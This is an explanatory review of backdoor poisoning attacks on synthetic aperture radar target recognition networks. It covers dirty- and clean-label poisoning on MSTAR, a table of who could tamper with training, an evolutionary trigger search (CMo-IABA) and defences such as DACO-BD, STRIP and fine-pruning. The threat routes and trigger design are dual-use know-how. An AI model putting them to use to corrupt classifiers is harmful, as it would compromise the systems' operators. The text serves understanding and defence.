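# Backdoor attacks on synthetic aperture radar target recognition models

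## How a radar image is classified and how a backdoor is planted

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) flies on an aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it gathers along the flight path into a detailed two-dimensional image. It works at night and through cloud, so armed forces use it to find and identify vehicles and ships in any weather. To identify an object, automatic target recognition (ATR) software takes an image chip, a small image cut out around the object, and assigns the object to a class, such as a type of tank. Most current ATR software uses neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples.

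A backdoor attack exploits that reliance on examples. The attacker tampers with training so that the network classifies ordinary chips correctly but outputs a label the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image. Researchers have studied such attacks on photograph classifiers since 2017, but only a few studies have planted backdoors in SAR classifiers. The differences between radar images and photographs affect almost every step of the attack.

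### From echoes to an image

An imaging radar sends pulses obliquely towards the ground, at right angles to the direction of flight, and records the echoes. One axis of the image is range, the line-of-sight distance from the radar. Doerry and Dickey's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?* explains that the radar finds range by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. According to Natural Resources Canada's *Viewing Geometry and Spatial Resolution*, two objects show up separately only if they are more than half a pulse length apart in range, so shorter pulses give finer detail. Very short pulses are impractical, so most systems send longer ones with a wide spread of frequencies and recover the fine detail by computation.

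The other axis runs along the flight path. Radar engineers often call it azimuth, but "azimuth angle" also means the target's heading relative to the radar's line of sight, so "cross-range" is less ambiguous. An ordinary radar can separate two objects in cross-range only if its beam is narrow, and a narrow beam needs a long antenna. Doerry and Dickey put the necessary length at several hundred metres in many cases, while aircraft usually carry antennas of one or two metres. SAR flies the small antenna over the necessary distance and processes the recorded echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. The Doppler effect is another way to explain how this works. Objects ahead of the aircraft return echoes at a slightly higher frequency and objects behind it at a slightly lower one, so an echo's frequency shows where along the track it came from.

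The processing produces a grid of resolution cells, each holding the combined echo from one small patch of the scene. Most SAR recognition research depends on MSTAR, a US collection of military vehicle images. Its cells measure one foot by one foot, and each image chip has 128 by 128 pixels (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*). A tank hull seven metres long therefore spans about 23 cells.

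### Scattering centres, shadow and speckle

In those 23 cells, the tank appears as a small group of bright spots on a dim, ragged shape, unlike in a photograph. How bright a surface appears depends on its roughness, its angle to the radar, and its moisture and electrical properties, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Target Interaction and Image Appearance*. Much of a vehicle's metal skin is smooth compared with the radar's wavelength, so it acts like a mirror and reflects most of the energy away from the radar. The bright spots come from the few parts that send energy straight back. A flat plate does this when it faces the radar. An inside corner, such as the angle between a deck and a turret wall, does it over a wider range of angles because the wave bounces from one face to the other and returns the way it came. A corner reflector, which consists of metal plates at right angles,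 is built for this purpose. Radar researchers use the term "scattering centres" for these strong, localised sources of echo.

The vehicle blocks the radar pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a shadow in the image. The shadow falls on the side away from the radar, so analysts can use it to determine the direction of illumination, as *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) does for images of a port. The shadow's length depends on the depression angle, which is the angle below the horizontal from the radar to the target. On flat ground, the length equals the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of that angle. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of about 8.2 metres at a depression angle of 17°, and of 2.5 metres at 45°.

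Changing the depression angle also changes which plates and corners face the radar, and classifiers are less accurate at angles they weren't trained on. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect on *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types that includes images at four depression angles. Shaya trained networks at some of the angles and tested them at the others, keeping the number of training chips constant. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out chips from that angle.

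Much smaller changes in azimuth angle can also matter. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) compares measured images of SLICY, a static test target made of basic geometric shapes that the MSTAR collectors imaged alongside the vehicles. When the azimuth changes from about 1° to about 4°, three extended bright features disappear, leaving mainly the responses from their end points. A long flat face is bright only while it points at the radar. The same effect applies to an object that someone adds to a scene as a trigger, so its appearance in the image will vary with the direction from which the radar passes.

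Speckle is the grainy, salt-and-pepper texture that covers every SAR image. One resolution cell usually contains many small reflectors, whose echo waves reinforce one another in some cells and cancel in others. Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Properties* gives the example of a large, uniform grass field. Without speckle, the field would appear in one light tone, but the echoes from individual blades of grass interfere, making some pixels brighter than average and others darker. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces speckle but also blurs fine detail. Speckle can obscure a faint backdoor trigger because the pixels around it vary randomly.

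### Planting the backdoor

A SAR classifier learns from chips labeled by class. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network weights to reduce the network's errors on those chips. For a new chip, the network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to corrupt this process, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits it with the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker first chooses a trigger and a target label, which is the class the network should assign to images containing the trigger. In one *BadNets* experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target label. The share of training images altered in this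 way is the poisoning rate. The network is then trained on the altered and unaltered images together. When it is later given an image that contains the trigger, it returns the target label.

The backdoor works because the trigger appears with only one label in the altered training set and a bright pixel is much easier to detect than the shape of a digit. Weights that respond to the trigger are therefore an easy way to reduce the training error. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks inside one, where the first classifies the digit and the second detects the trigger and overrides the first's answer. They found filters in the first layer of a backdoored digit network that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of true and false digits, the error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the unpoisoned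 network's, so a user who tests the network on such images would see almost no sign of the backdoor.

Radar datasets are small, so attackers alter few images. The usual MSTAR experiment trains on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and tests on chips taken at 15°. With one vehicle for each of the ten classes, the counts that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list add up to 2,747 training chips and 2,425 test chips, and *SAVERS* (2018) gives the same training total. A poisoning rate of 5% then means about 137 altered chips. Other researchers include extra vehicles of two types, which brings the totals to 3,671 and 3,203, and the number of altered chips at the same rate to about 184. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes this larger version as the standard one.

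Suppose the attacker uses the smaller set and picks the T72 tank, which has 232 training chips, as the target label. The attacker alters 137 chips from the other nine classes and relabels them T72. The set then contains 369 chips labelled T72, and 37% of them carry the trigger, which appears under no other label. A quoted poisoning rate depends on whether the altered chips replace the originals or are added to them. Gu and colleagues added altered copies and kept the originals. Doing the same with MSTAR would enlarge the set to 2,884 chips, of which 4.75% would be altered.

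### Wrong labels and right ones

The attack just described is called dirty-label poisoning because the altered chips show one vehicle but are labeled as another. Clean-label poisoning alters only chips that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels.

Wrong labels can expose a backdoor attack. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 poisoned photographs among 50,000. As a simple filter, they trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to pick out the training images whose labels fitted worst. The 300 or so most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels were obviously wrong.

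Visual inspection is less useful for catching wrong labels in radar images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that only a trained and experienced eye can tell SAR target images apart, so an inspector might see nothing wrong with a T62 labeled T72. A statistical filter could still flag the image. The inspector could also check the collection records, since MSTAR comes with substantial metadata, but a supplier willing to falsify labels may falsify those too. A wrong label also doesn't prove an attack. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) treats label errors as an ordinary nuisance and proposes a method for training on datasets that contain them.

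Clean-label poisoning avoids the problem but creates a harder one for the attacker, because if a chip really shows a T72, the network can learn its label from the tank without relying on the trigger. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by adding only a trigger to correctly labelled photographs. Even when they altered 25% of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one target class. The attacks worked when they also distorted the poisoned images slightly, which made the object harder to recognise and the network more reliant on the trigger. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

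Clean-label attacks on MSTAR quickly run out of samples to alter. A 5% poisoning rate would mean altering 137 chips, or 59% of the T72 class, and altering all 232 chips in that class would give a rate of only 8.4%. A 5% clean-label attack is therefore a very different intervention from a 5% dirty-label attack, even though both alter the same number of files.

### Measuring success

Two figures describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the ordinary test score:

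*clean accuracy = untriggered test chips that the model classifies correctly ÷ all untriggered test chips*

It has to stay close to the score of an unpoisoned model, or the user will reject the network. The attack success rate measures the backdoor itself:

*attack success rate = triggered test chips from other classes that the model assigns to the target label ÷ all triggered test chips from other classes*

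Tsipras and colleagues define the attack success rate as the probability that *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* ≠ *t*. Here *f* is the model, *T* is the function that adds the trigger, *x* is a chip with true class *y*, and *t* is the target label. The smaller MSTAR test set has 2,229 chips from classes other than T72. If T72 is the target label, a success rate of 95% means that the model classifies about 2,118 of those chips as T72 when the trigger is added.

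Some researchers include the target class when measuring the attack success rate. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) do so in *DeBackdoor* and point out that the difference is small when the rate is close to 100%. The difference is larger for weak attacks. If the target class is T72, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 0% with the target class excluded and 8% with it included, because 196 of the 2,425 test chips are T72s.

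### Backdoors, evasion and the unpoisoned model

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change to the input that makes a network fail, without tampering with its training. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) does this to SAR classifiers by warping the image, with larger changes in the background than on the vehicle. *SAIPAS* (2025) searches for an arrangement of simulated reflectors that makes the classifier wrong from many viewing angles. A backdoor attacker creates a weakness instead of having to find an existing one, and is much freer in choosing the pattern. However, NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. Researchers may also define success differently for the two kinds of attack. Any wrong class counts in *SAIPAS*, while a backdoor with a target label has to produce that label.

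In a SAR experiment, errors caused by a backdoor are easy to confuse with errors caused simply by the trigger altering the image, which can fool even an unpoisoned network. To separate the two, an experimenter trains a second model on the same data without the poisoning and tests it on the same triggered chips.

Gu and colleagues ran this control on a traffic-sign detector. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a sticky note, meant to make the network give any wrong answer. On the unpoisoned network, the square cut average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 72.6%. On the backdoored network, it cut average accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. The square therefore caused some errors without poisoning, but far fewer than with it. In their other attack with the same square, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of altered stop signs as speed-limit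 signs, but they reported no matching figure for the unpoisoned network.

A control test on a model without a backdoor matters more for radar than for road signs. A sticky note is not part of a stop sign, and a good classifier should learn to ignore it. But a reflector next to a tank adds a bright scattering centre, the same kind of feature that distinguishes one tank from another. The reflector may well cause errors even without a backdoor, and the model may assign several vehicles to the same wrong class if the extra bright spot makes them resemble it.

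For an attack with a target label, the experimenter needs to know how often the unpoisoned model assigns triggered chips to that label, using the same formula as for the poisoned model. The fall in the unpoisoned model's accuracy is a less suitable comparison because it also counts chips assigned to other wrong labels. In a hypothetical study, the attack success rate is 95%. If the unpoisoned model already assigns 60% of the triggered chips to the target label, poisoning has added 35 points, and much of the result is evasion, because the trigger also fools a model that was never poisoned. If the unpoisoned model assigns only 2% of them to that label, poisoning has added 93 points, and the backdoor accounts for most of the result.

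### Who could tamper, and with what

An attacker needs a way to influence training and a way to make the trigger appear when the classifier is in use. Every attacker must make the trigger appear by either editing the image before it reaches the classifier or putting something in front of the radar. The ways to influence training differ considerably in what they allow, especially in whether the attacker can change labels.

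| Who tampers | Images | Labels | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The chips it delivers | Only if it also supplies the labels | None |
| Provider of pretrained weights | Those used for pretraining | Those used for pretraining, if any | Pretraining, but not the user's later training |
| Participant in shared training | Its own | Its own | Its own, plus the updates it sends |
| Someone who alters the scene during collection | Only what the radar sees | None | None |

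A data supplier that also labels its chips can carry out the dirty-label attack exactly as Gu and colleagues describe it. If the customer does the labelling, the supplier can use only the clean-label version. A contractor that trains the whole model for a customer has more power than any of the four, because it controls the images, the labels and the training, and the customer sees only the finished network and its test score.

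An attacker can also plant a backdoor less directly, through pretrained weights. Many developers download a network pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Shaya, for example, fine-tuned every layer of SARATR-X, a public network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, to recognise vehicles. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with SARATR-X, but a backdoor in such a file would reach every user who downloaded it. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They retrained a backdoored detector for American traffic signs on clean images of Swedish ones, and the trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a comparison network without the backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor's effect was much weaker than in the original network, and it lowered accuracy without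 steering the answer to a chosen label. Gu and colleagues also left the network's early layers unchanged during retraining. Fine-tuning every layer, as Shaya did, gives the user's clean data more opportunity to overwrite a backdoor.

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their images. Each trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model updates to a central server. In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker fully controls one or more participants, including their images, labels and local training, but cannot see anyone else's data. The server cannot see the images either, so nobody outside a compromised organisation can notice wrong labels.

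In the last route, the attacker needs no access to a computer and instead alters the scene while a radar team collects training images, for instance by leaving a reflective object beside certain vehicles. Reflectors are normal equipment at such sites. The *ATRNet-STAR* team set out corner reflectors to measure resolution, along with a reference target similar to SLICY, so a careful log of every object on the site would help a team spot one that does not belong. The attacker cannot influence the labels, because the collectors know where they parked each vehicle and label the images accordingly. The poisoning is therefore clean-label, and without access to the image files the attacker cannot use the pixel-level distortions that made clean-label attacks succeed for Tsipras and colleagues. One advantage over editing files is that the trigger in the training images is a genuine radar echo, with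 the real object's speckle and dependence on angle. An attacker who paints a trigger into image files and plans to activate it later with a physical object has to make the painted version similar enough to an echo that the radar has not yet recorded.

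## Pixel triggers chosen by evolutionary search, and a defence by data augmentation

An attacker who edits image files can give any pixel any value, even one a radar could not have recorded. The earliest backdoor attacks on remote sensing classifiers edited ordinary aerial and satellite photographs in this way. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to SAR images and uses a search algorithm to choose which pixels to change.

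### Backdoors in aerial and satellite photographs

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) classes the *BadNets* attack as static because the attacker puts the same block of pixels in the same position in every image. The block is visible to anyone who looks at the images. In the Blended attack, also from 2017, the attacker lays a faint picture, such as one of Hello Kitty, over the whole image. Wu, Chen and colleagues, who built the BackdoorBench collection of attacks and defences, describe Blended as an extension of *BadNets* towards an invisible trigger. WaNet, from 2021, bends the image slightly instead of adding a picture.

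Brewer, Lin and Runfola planted the first backdoor in a satellite image classifier, according to Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*. Brewer and colleagues used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, which covers about 1% of an image measuring 256 by 256. Dräger and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would not notice. They used a wavelet transform, which separates an image into a coarse, blurred version and layers of fine detail. They applied it to a clean image and to a trigger image, mixed the two coarse versions, and rebuilt the picture with the clean image's own detail:

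*new coarse version = 0.6 × coarse version of the clean image + 0.4 × coarse version of the trigger image*

The process removes the trigger's sharp edges, so the altered image looks almost the same as the original. The trigger image was either an average of pictures from ten classes ("Mixup") or ten strips cut from such pictures ("Mixcut"). The attack altered 30% of the training images, which would be 824 chips in the smaller MSTAR training set.

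The results for ResNet18, a widely used network, depend heavily on the dataset. The UC Merced training set has 1,050 aerial photographs, and the AID training set has 5,000 Google Earth images.

| Attack | UC Merced: clean accuracy | UC Merced: attack success | AID: clean accuracy | AID: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| *BadNets* patch | 86.7% | 42.4% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
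| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| WaNet | 82.7% | 21.3% | 76.8% | 23.9% |
| Wavelet (Mixcut) | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

On UC Merced, the wavelet attack succeeds about twice as often as either patch, but on AID the patches come within about five percentage points of it. The two datasets differ in more than size, but this change is a reason not to treat a ranking of attacks on one small dataset, such as MSTAR, as a general result.

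Dräger and colleagues gave each altered image the label of the next class in the list, but counted any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success. Their main tables compare an unpoisoned network on clean images with a poisoned network on triggered ones. An unpoisoned network would probably also misclassify some images that take 40% of their coarse content from another picture, so part of the 88.8% success rate may be evasion rather than an effect of the poisoning.

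Later researchers also tried to hide the trigger. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, made triggers that blend into the background terrain. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OOBA*, moved from image classification to object detection.

### How CMo-IABA searches for a trigger

CMo-IABA stands for "constrained multi-objective invisible and adaptive backdoor attack". Zeng and colleagues start with triggers made at random. Each consists of a set of pixels to which they add noise drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. An algorithm then improves these triggers with two goals in view. One is a high attack success rate. The other is a small L2 distance between the triggered chip and the clean one:

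*L2 distance = √(sum over all pixels of (triggered value − clean value)²)*

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 25 pixels by 0.2 each gives an L2 distance of 1, as does changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each. Zeng and colleagues treat a small distance as a sign that the trigger is invisible. They also limit the difference in classification error between the backdoored network and a clean one, to keep the backdoor from spoiling the network's ordinary performance.

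The two goals conflict, because a fainter trigger is usually harder for the network to detect. One could merge them into a single score, but someone would have to decide beforehand how much success is worth how much distance. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues published in 2002, avoids that decision by keeping a range of compromises. It ranks candidates by non-dominated sorting. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Take three invented triggers:

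| Trigger | Attack success rate | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 6 |
| B | 90% | 2 |
| C | 85% | 4 |

B dominates C because it succeeds more often and changes the image less. A succeeds more often than B but changes the image more, so neither dominates the other. A and B form the first front because nothing dominates either of them. The algorithm then sets them aside and repeats the comparison among the rest, which puts C in the second front. If only two candidates could survive, NSGA-II would keep A and B.

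When a front has more members than available places, NSGA-II keeps the candidates with the fewest close neighbours on the two goals. Without that rule, the population could drift towards many near-copies of B. When there is a limit, such as the one on clean accuracy, the standard rule for NSGA-II ranks any candidate that meets it ahead of any that breaks it. If clean accuracy may fall by at most two percentage points and trigger A lowers it by five, A ranks behind C despite A's 98% success rate.

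The search then makes new candidates from the surviving triggers through crossover, which combines parts of two triggers, and mutation, which makes small random changes to one. Zeng and colleagues designed their own versions of both operations for a discrete form of NSGA-II, which suits this problem because each pixel either belongs to the trigger or does not. After many rounds, the attacker can choose from a set of triggers that ranges from faint and less reliable to strong and more reliable.

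Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also use evolutionary search in *LADDER*, but for triggers in ordinary images. They optimise several goals at once and shape the trigger in both the pixels and the image's frequency content. They assume that the attacker does not know the victim's model.

This kind of search can take a lot of computation. A backdoor trigger's success rate depends on training, so an attacker who wants an exact score for a candidate has to train a network with it. Fifty candidates over 100 rounds would take 5,000 training runs if each candidate had its own. A Chinese patent filing by the same team (Li, Weng and colleagues), *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method*, outlines their procedure. They first train a clean model, then search offline for the best trigger, add that trigger to the data, and train the clean model further on the altered set. Continuing from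 a trained model usually takes less time than starting from random weights, and MSTAR chips are small, which also shortens training.

The procedure suits a contractor that trains the whole model, because it can measure each trigger on the network it will deliver. A data supplier would have to run the search on its own network and hope that the trigger also works on the customer's. Success on six types of network would not show that a trigger found on one network works on another if the search had run separately for each type.

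### The results and the claim to be first

Zeng and colleagues tested CMo-IABA on MSTAR and on FUSAR-Ship, a set of satellite radar images of ships. They used six types of neural network and compared their trigger with five existing backdoor attacks. They report in the abstract that it outperformed all five in attack success rate and L2 distance.

The L2 part of that comparison is weak evidence, because CMo-IABA searches for small distances, while a *BadNets* patch replaces a block of pixels and was not designed to keep the distance small. A fairer test would hold the L2 distance fixed and compare success rates, or hold the success rate fixed and compare distances. The comparison of success rates is more informative, but how informative depends on the poisoning rate and on how an unpoisoned network responds to the same trigger. The search can also inflate the success rate, since the best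 of thousands of triggers scores well partly by chance on the chips used to select it. The final score therefore has to come from different chips.

Zeng and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that no earlier research had studied backdoor attacks on neural networks that classify SAR images. Two years earlier, most of the same team had published *DACO-BD* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a defence for SAR classifiers that they tested against five backdoor attacks. *CMo-IABA* cites neither that paper nor a 2025 attack that computed its triggers from a radar scattering model. The second omission is easier to excuse, because the team was still consulting the MSTAR website on 27 June 2025 and the two projects may therefore have overlapped.

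In the patent filing, Li and colleagues make the narrower claim that their automatic, multi-objective search for a SAR trigger is the first of its kind. *DACO-BD* does not contradict this, because its search is for defences.

### Weakening a backdoor with data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images, such as shifted, rotated or blurred ones, so that it learns to ignore those changes. It can also weaken a backdoor whose trigger sets the same pixels to the same values in every poisoned image. Blurring mixes those values with neighbouring ones, and added noise hides some of them. The vehicle stays easier to recognise because its shape covers hundreds of pixels.

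Augmentation does not always help. If the training program shifts a whole image by five pixels, the trigger moves with it and stays intact. From many such copies, the network may learn to recognise the trigger anywhere in the image, which would make the backdoor more robust. A defender therefore has to find changes that damage the trigger more than they damage the image of the vehicle.

DACO-BD, short for "data augmentation combinatorial optimization-based backdoor defense", automates that choice. It searches for a combination of augmentations, and the number of augmentations in the combination can vary. The search space grows quickly. With ten augmentations to choose from, no repeats, and an order that matters, there are 5,860 possible sequences of one to four steps. Zeng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm with crossover and mutation, but unlike CMo-IABA it merges the two goals into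 a single score, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

*score = w₁ × change in test error + w₂ × attack success rate*

The weights *w₁* and *w₂* can change which defence the search selects. Suppose one combination raises the test error by 1 percentage point and leaves the attack success rate at 20%, while another raises the error by 6 points and leaves the success rate at 5%. With equal weights, the scores are 21 and 11, and the search selects the stronger defence. If the defender weights lost accuracy five times as heavily, the scores become 25 and 35, and the search selects the milder one. An operator who seldom expects an attack might well choose the second weighting, which would leave a backdoor that works 20% of the time.

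Zeng and colleagues tested DACO-BD against five types of backdoor attack. They report that it gave satisfactory protection with little loss of performance, and that it did better than four existing defences and a classifier originally designed for hyperspectral images. The evidence on radar images comes from only two of their three datasets, MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship. They also call the third, UC Merced, a SAR dataset, but it consists of colour photographs taken from the air in visible light, according to Dräger and colleagues, who used it too.

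Fewer augmentations also make sense for radar images. Flipping or rotating a photograph taken from directly above gives another image that a camera could have taken. Flipping a SAR chip along the range axis moves the shadow to the side facing the radar, where no radar could produce it, and rotating the chip by 90° puts the shadow to one side. Training on such chips may reduce accuracy even if the same augmentation does not reduce it on UC Merced.

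A larger difficulty is that a real defender does not know the trigger, and so cannot measure the attack success rate that the score requires. Li, Weng and colleagues get around this in a second patent filing, *Data enhancement system and method for SAR image DNN classification model*, by building poisoned SAR datasets with several known attacks and optimising the augmentations against those. The resulting augmentations may work better against these attacks than against an unfamiliar one. An experimenter could measure the difference by leaving one attack out of the search and using it only in the final test. CMo-IABA would be an obvious candidate, since its scattered noise has little in common with a solid patch. *CMo-IABA* does not cite *DACO-BD*, so it presumably does not test one against the other.

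### STRIP and fine-pruning

Two widely used defences from photograph classification need no training on known attacks. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image as it arrives at a trained model. It makes many copies and blends each with a different clean image. On an ordinary input, the blending disturbs the object, so the model's predictions vary. On a triggered input, the trigger tends to override everything else, so the model keeps predicting the target label.

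Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training images and relabelled those images as 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and assigned 99.86% of triggered digits to class 7. Its predictions varied widely when they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, but were all 7 when they first added the square to the 8.

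STRIP measures the variation by entropy. For a model with ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when the model gives one answer with complete certainty on every copy, to about 3.3 bits, when it spreads its probability evenly over all ten. STRIP rejects an image when the entropy falls below a threshold, which the defender sets using only clean images. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean images let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. They reported no errors of either kind on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs.

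STRIP depends on the trigger surviving the blending, and a trigger that an algorithm has made as faint as possible may not. An equal blend of two chips halves the trigger's change to each pixel and adds the second chip's speckle and bright spots. If the trigger then fails, the model's answers vary and STRIP accepts the image as clean. However, such a fragile trigger would be less dependable for the attacker.

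Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, repairs the model instead of screening its inputs. The defender runs clean images through the network and records how strongly each unit in a late layer responds. Units that hardly respond may be there only to detect the trigger, so the defender removes the least active ones, a few at a time, until clean accuracy starts to fall. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean images, because an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into units that clean images also use.

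Radar could produce that overlap without any effort from the attacker. If the trigger looks like a bright scattering centre, the units that respond to it may also respond to the bright spots on ordinary tanks. Those units would stay active on clean chips, so pruning would leave them in place. A pattern of noise across scattered pixels resembles nothing on a vehicle and may be easier to prune away. The fine-tuning step also needs clean chips, which a user whose only training data came from the attacker might not have.

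Tests on optical satellite images raise some doubt about both defences. In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) used EuroSat, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes, with 13 bands per image that record different wavelengths. They added a white square to 10% of the training images from each class and relabelled those images "River". Eight defences, including STRIP and fine-pruning, had difficulty detecting or removing the backdoor. When they confined the square to some of the bands, all eight defences failed.

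The confined version has no direct counterpart on MSTAR, where classifiers usually take a single channel of brightness values. The plain version, which is more relevant, used a simple, visible patch. STRIP detected patches of this kind almost without error on digits and traffic signs but performed poorly on images of terrain, so a defence's success on everyday pictures is a poor guide to its success on images from another sensor.

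### L2 distance and triggers that have to exist as objects

CMo-IABA treats L2 distance as a measure of invisibility. This is a reasonable but rough approximation for an attacker who edits files. In a 128 by 128 pixel chip of a tank, with values between 0 and 1, brightening a block of 5 by 5 pixels by 0.9 gives an L2 distance of 4.5. Brightening all 16,384 pixels by 0.035 gives almost the same distance. The block looks like a bright object beside the tank, while the uniform change would be very hard to see.

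L2 distance also compares the triggered chip with its clean original, which an inspector does not have. The inspector can only compare it with other chips, which vary a good deal because of speckle. Hou and colleagues warn that attackers can use speckle to conceal triggers. A change with an L2 distance large enough to stand out in a smooth photograph may go unnoticed in a speckled chip.

The measure means much less for an attacker who wants to put an object in front of the radar. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* contrasts optical images, which show what the eye would see, with SAR images, which follow from the equations of radar imaging. An object cannot change one chosen pixel without affecting its neighbours, because the processing spreads even a tiny reflector's echo over a small patch of the image. Changing a hundred scattered pixels would require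 about a hundred separate objects. If the noise is centred on zero, about half of those pixels would also have to become darker. An added object can darken part of the scene by blocking or absorbing the pulses, but it cannot darken scattered individual pixels.

Even a brighter pixel is hard to produce reliably, because the object's echo interferes with the ground's, just as the small echoes that cause speckle interfere with one another. Suppose the ground in one cell returns an echo of strength 1 and a new object in the same cell returns one of strength 0.5. The combined echo has a strength of 1.5 if the waves line up and 0.5 if they oppose each other. MSTAR's radar used a wavelength of about three centimetres, so moving the object roughly eight millimetres along the line of sight changes the round trip by half a wavelength, enough to switch between the two cases. A trigger defined by small,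 exact changes in pixel values would require placing the object more precisely than anyone could maintain from one radar pass to the next.

Researchers who study evasion attacks on SAR have made the same criticism of pixel-level methods. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) object that many attacks alter the image arbitrarily and ignore whether they could be carried out on real radar imagery. According to *A Physically Realizable Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Target Recognition Model*, real SAR systems cannot produce the images that earlier attacks require. A backdoor attacker can choose a pattern more freely, because training can teach the network to respond to almost any consistent one, but the radar must still record it.

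A small L2 distance still has one physical meaning. The object returns a weak echo, so an analyst studying the image is less likely to notice it. But speckle and clutter can also hide a weak echo from the classifier more easily. Gao and colleagues observe that physical backdoor attacks generally place no limit on the size of the change, so that the trigger still works from different viewpoints and distances and in different light. They add that visibility to humans often does not matter, since many models run without anyone watching. Where people do watch, they may see the object itself, and L2 distance doesn't measure how suspicious it looks. For example, a metal reflector that goes unnoticed at a test range might attract attention almost anywhere else.

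## Triggers computed from a radar scattering model

An attacker who plans to activate a backdoor with a physical object can compute the object's radar echo from a formula and add it to existing training images. F. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CMo-IABA, built such a backdoor in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in SAR Target Recognition with ASCM-Based Physically Realizable Triggers*. Their formula is the attributed scattering centre model (ASCM), which radar engineers use to describe the bright spots on vehicles.

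Hou and colleagues cite this study when they describe the attack that their defence has to stop. Their trigger is a "scatterer" of 3 by 3 bright pixels, which they blend into the image with a frequency mask. The citation does not make clear which of these features come from the earlier study. The title and citation identify the kind of attack, but Hou and colleagues repeat none of the study's datasets, networks, poisoning rates or success rates, so we cannot tell from them how well it works.

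In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) give the scattering model's formula and the imaging steps in full, although they use them for evasion attacks.

### The attributed scattering centre model

When the radar's wavelength is short compared with the vehicle, the total echo is close to the sum of the echoes from its individual scattering centres. The model, which *SAIPAS* credits to Potter and Moses (1997), gives the echo of one scattering centre as:

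*E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c) · sinc(2πfL sin(φ − φ₀)/c) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)*

Here *f* is the radar frequency, *f_c* is the centre of the radar's frequency band, *c* is the speed of light, and *j* is the square root of −1. The angle *φ* is the radar's direction, measured from the middle of the short arc over which it collects one image. The result *E* is a complex number that gives the echo's strength and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. The other seven quantities describe the scattering centre.

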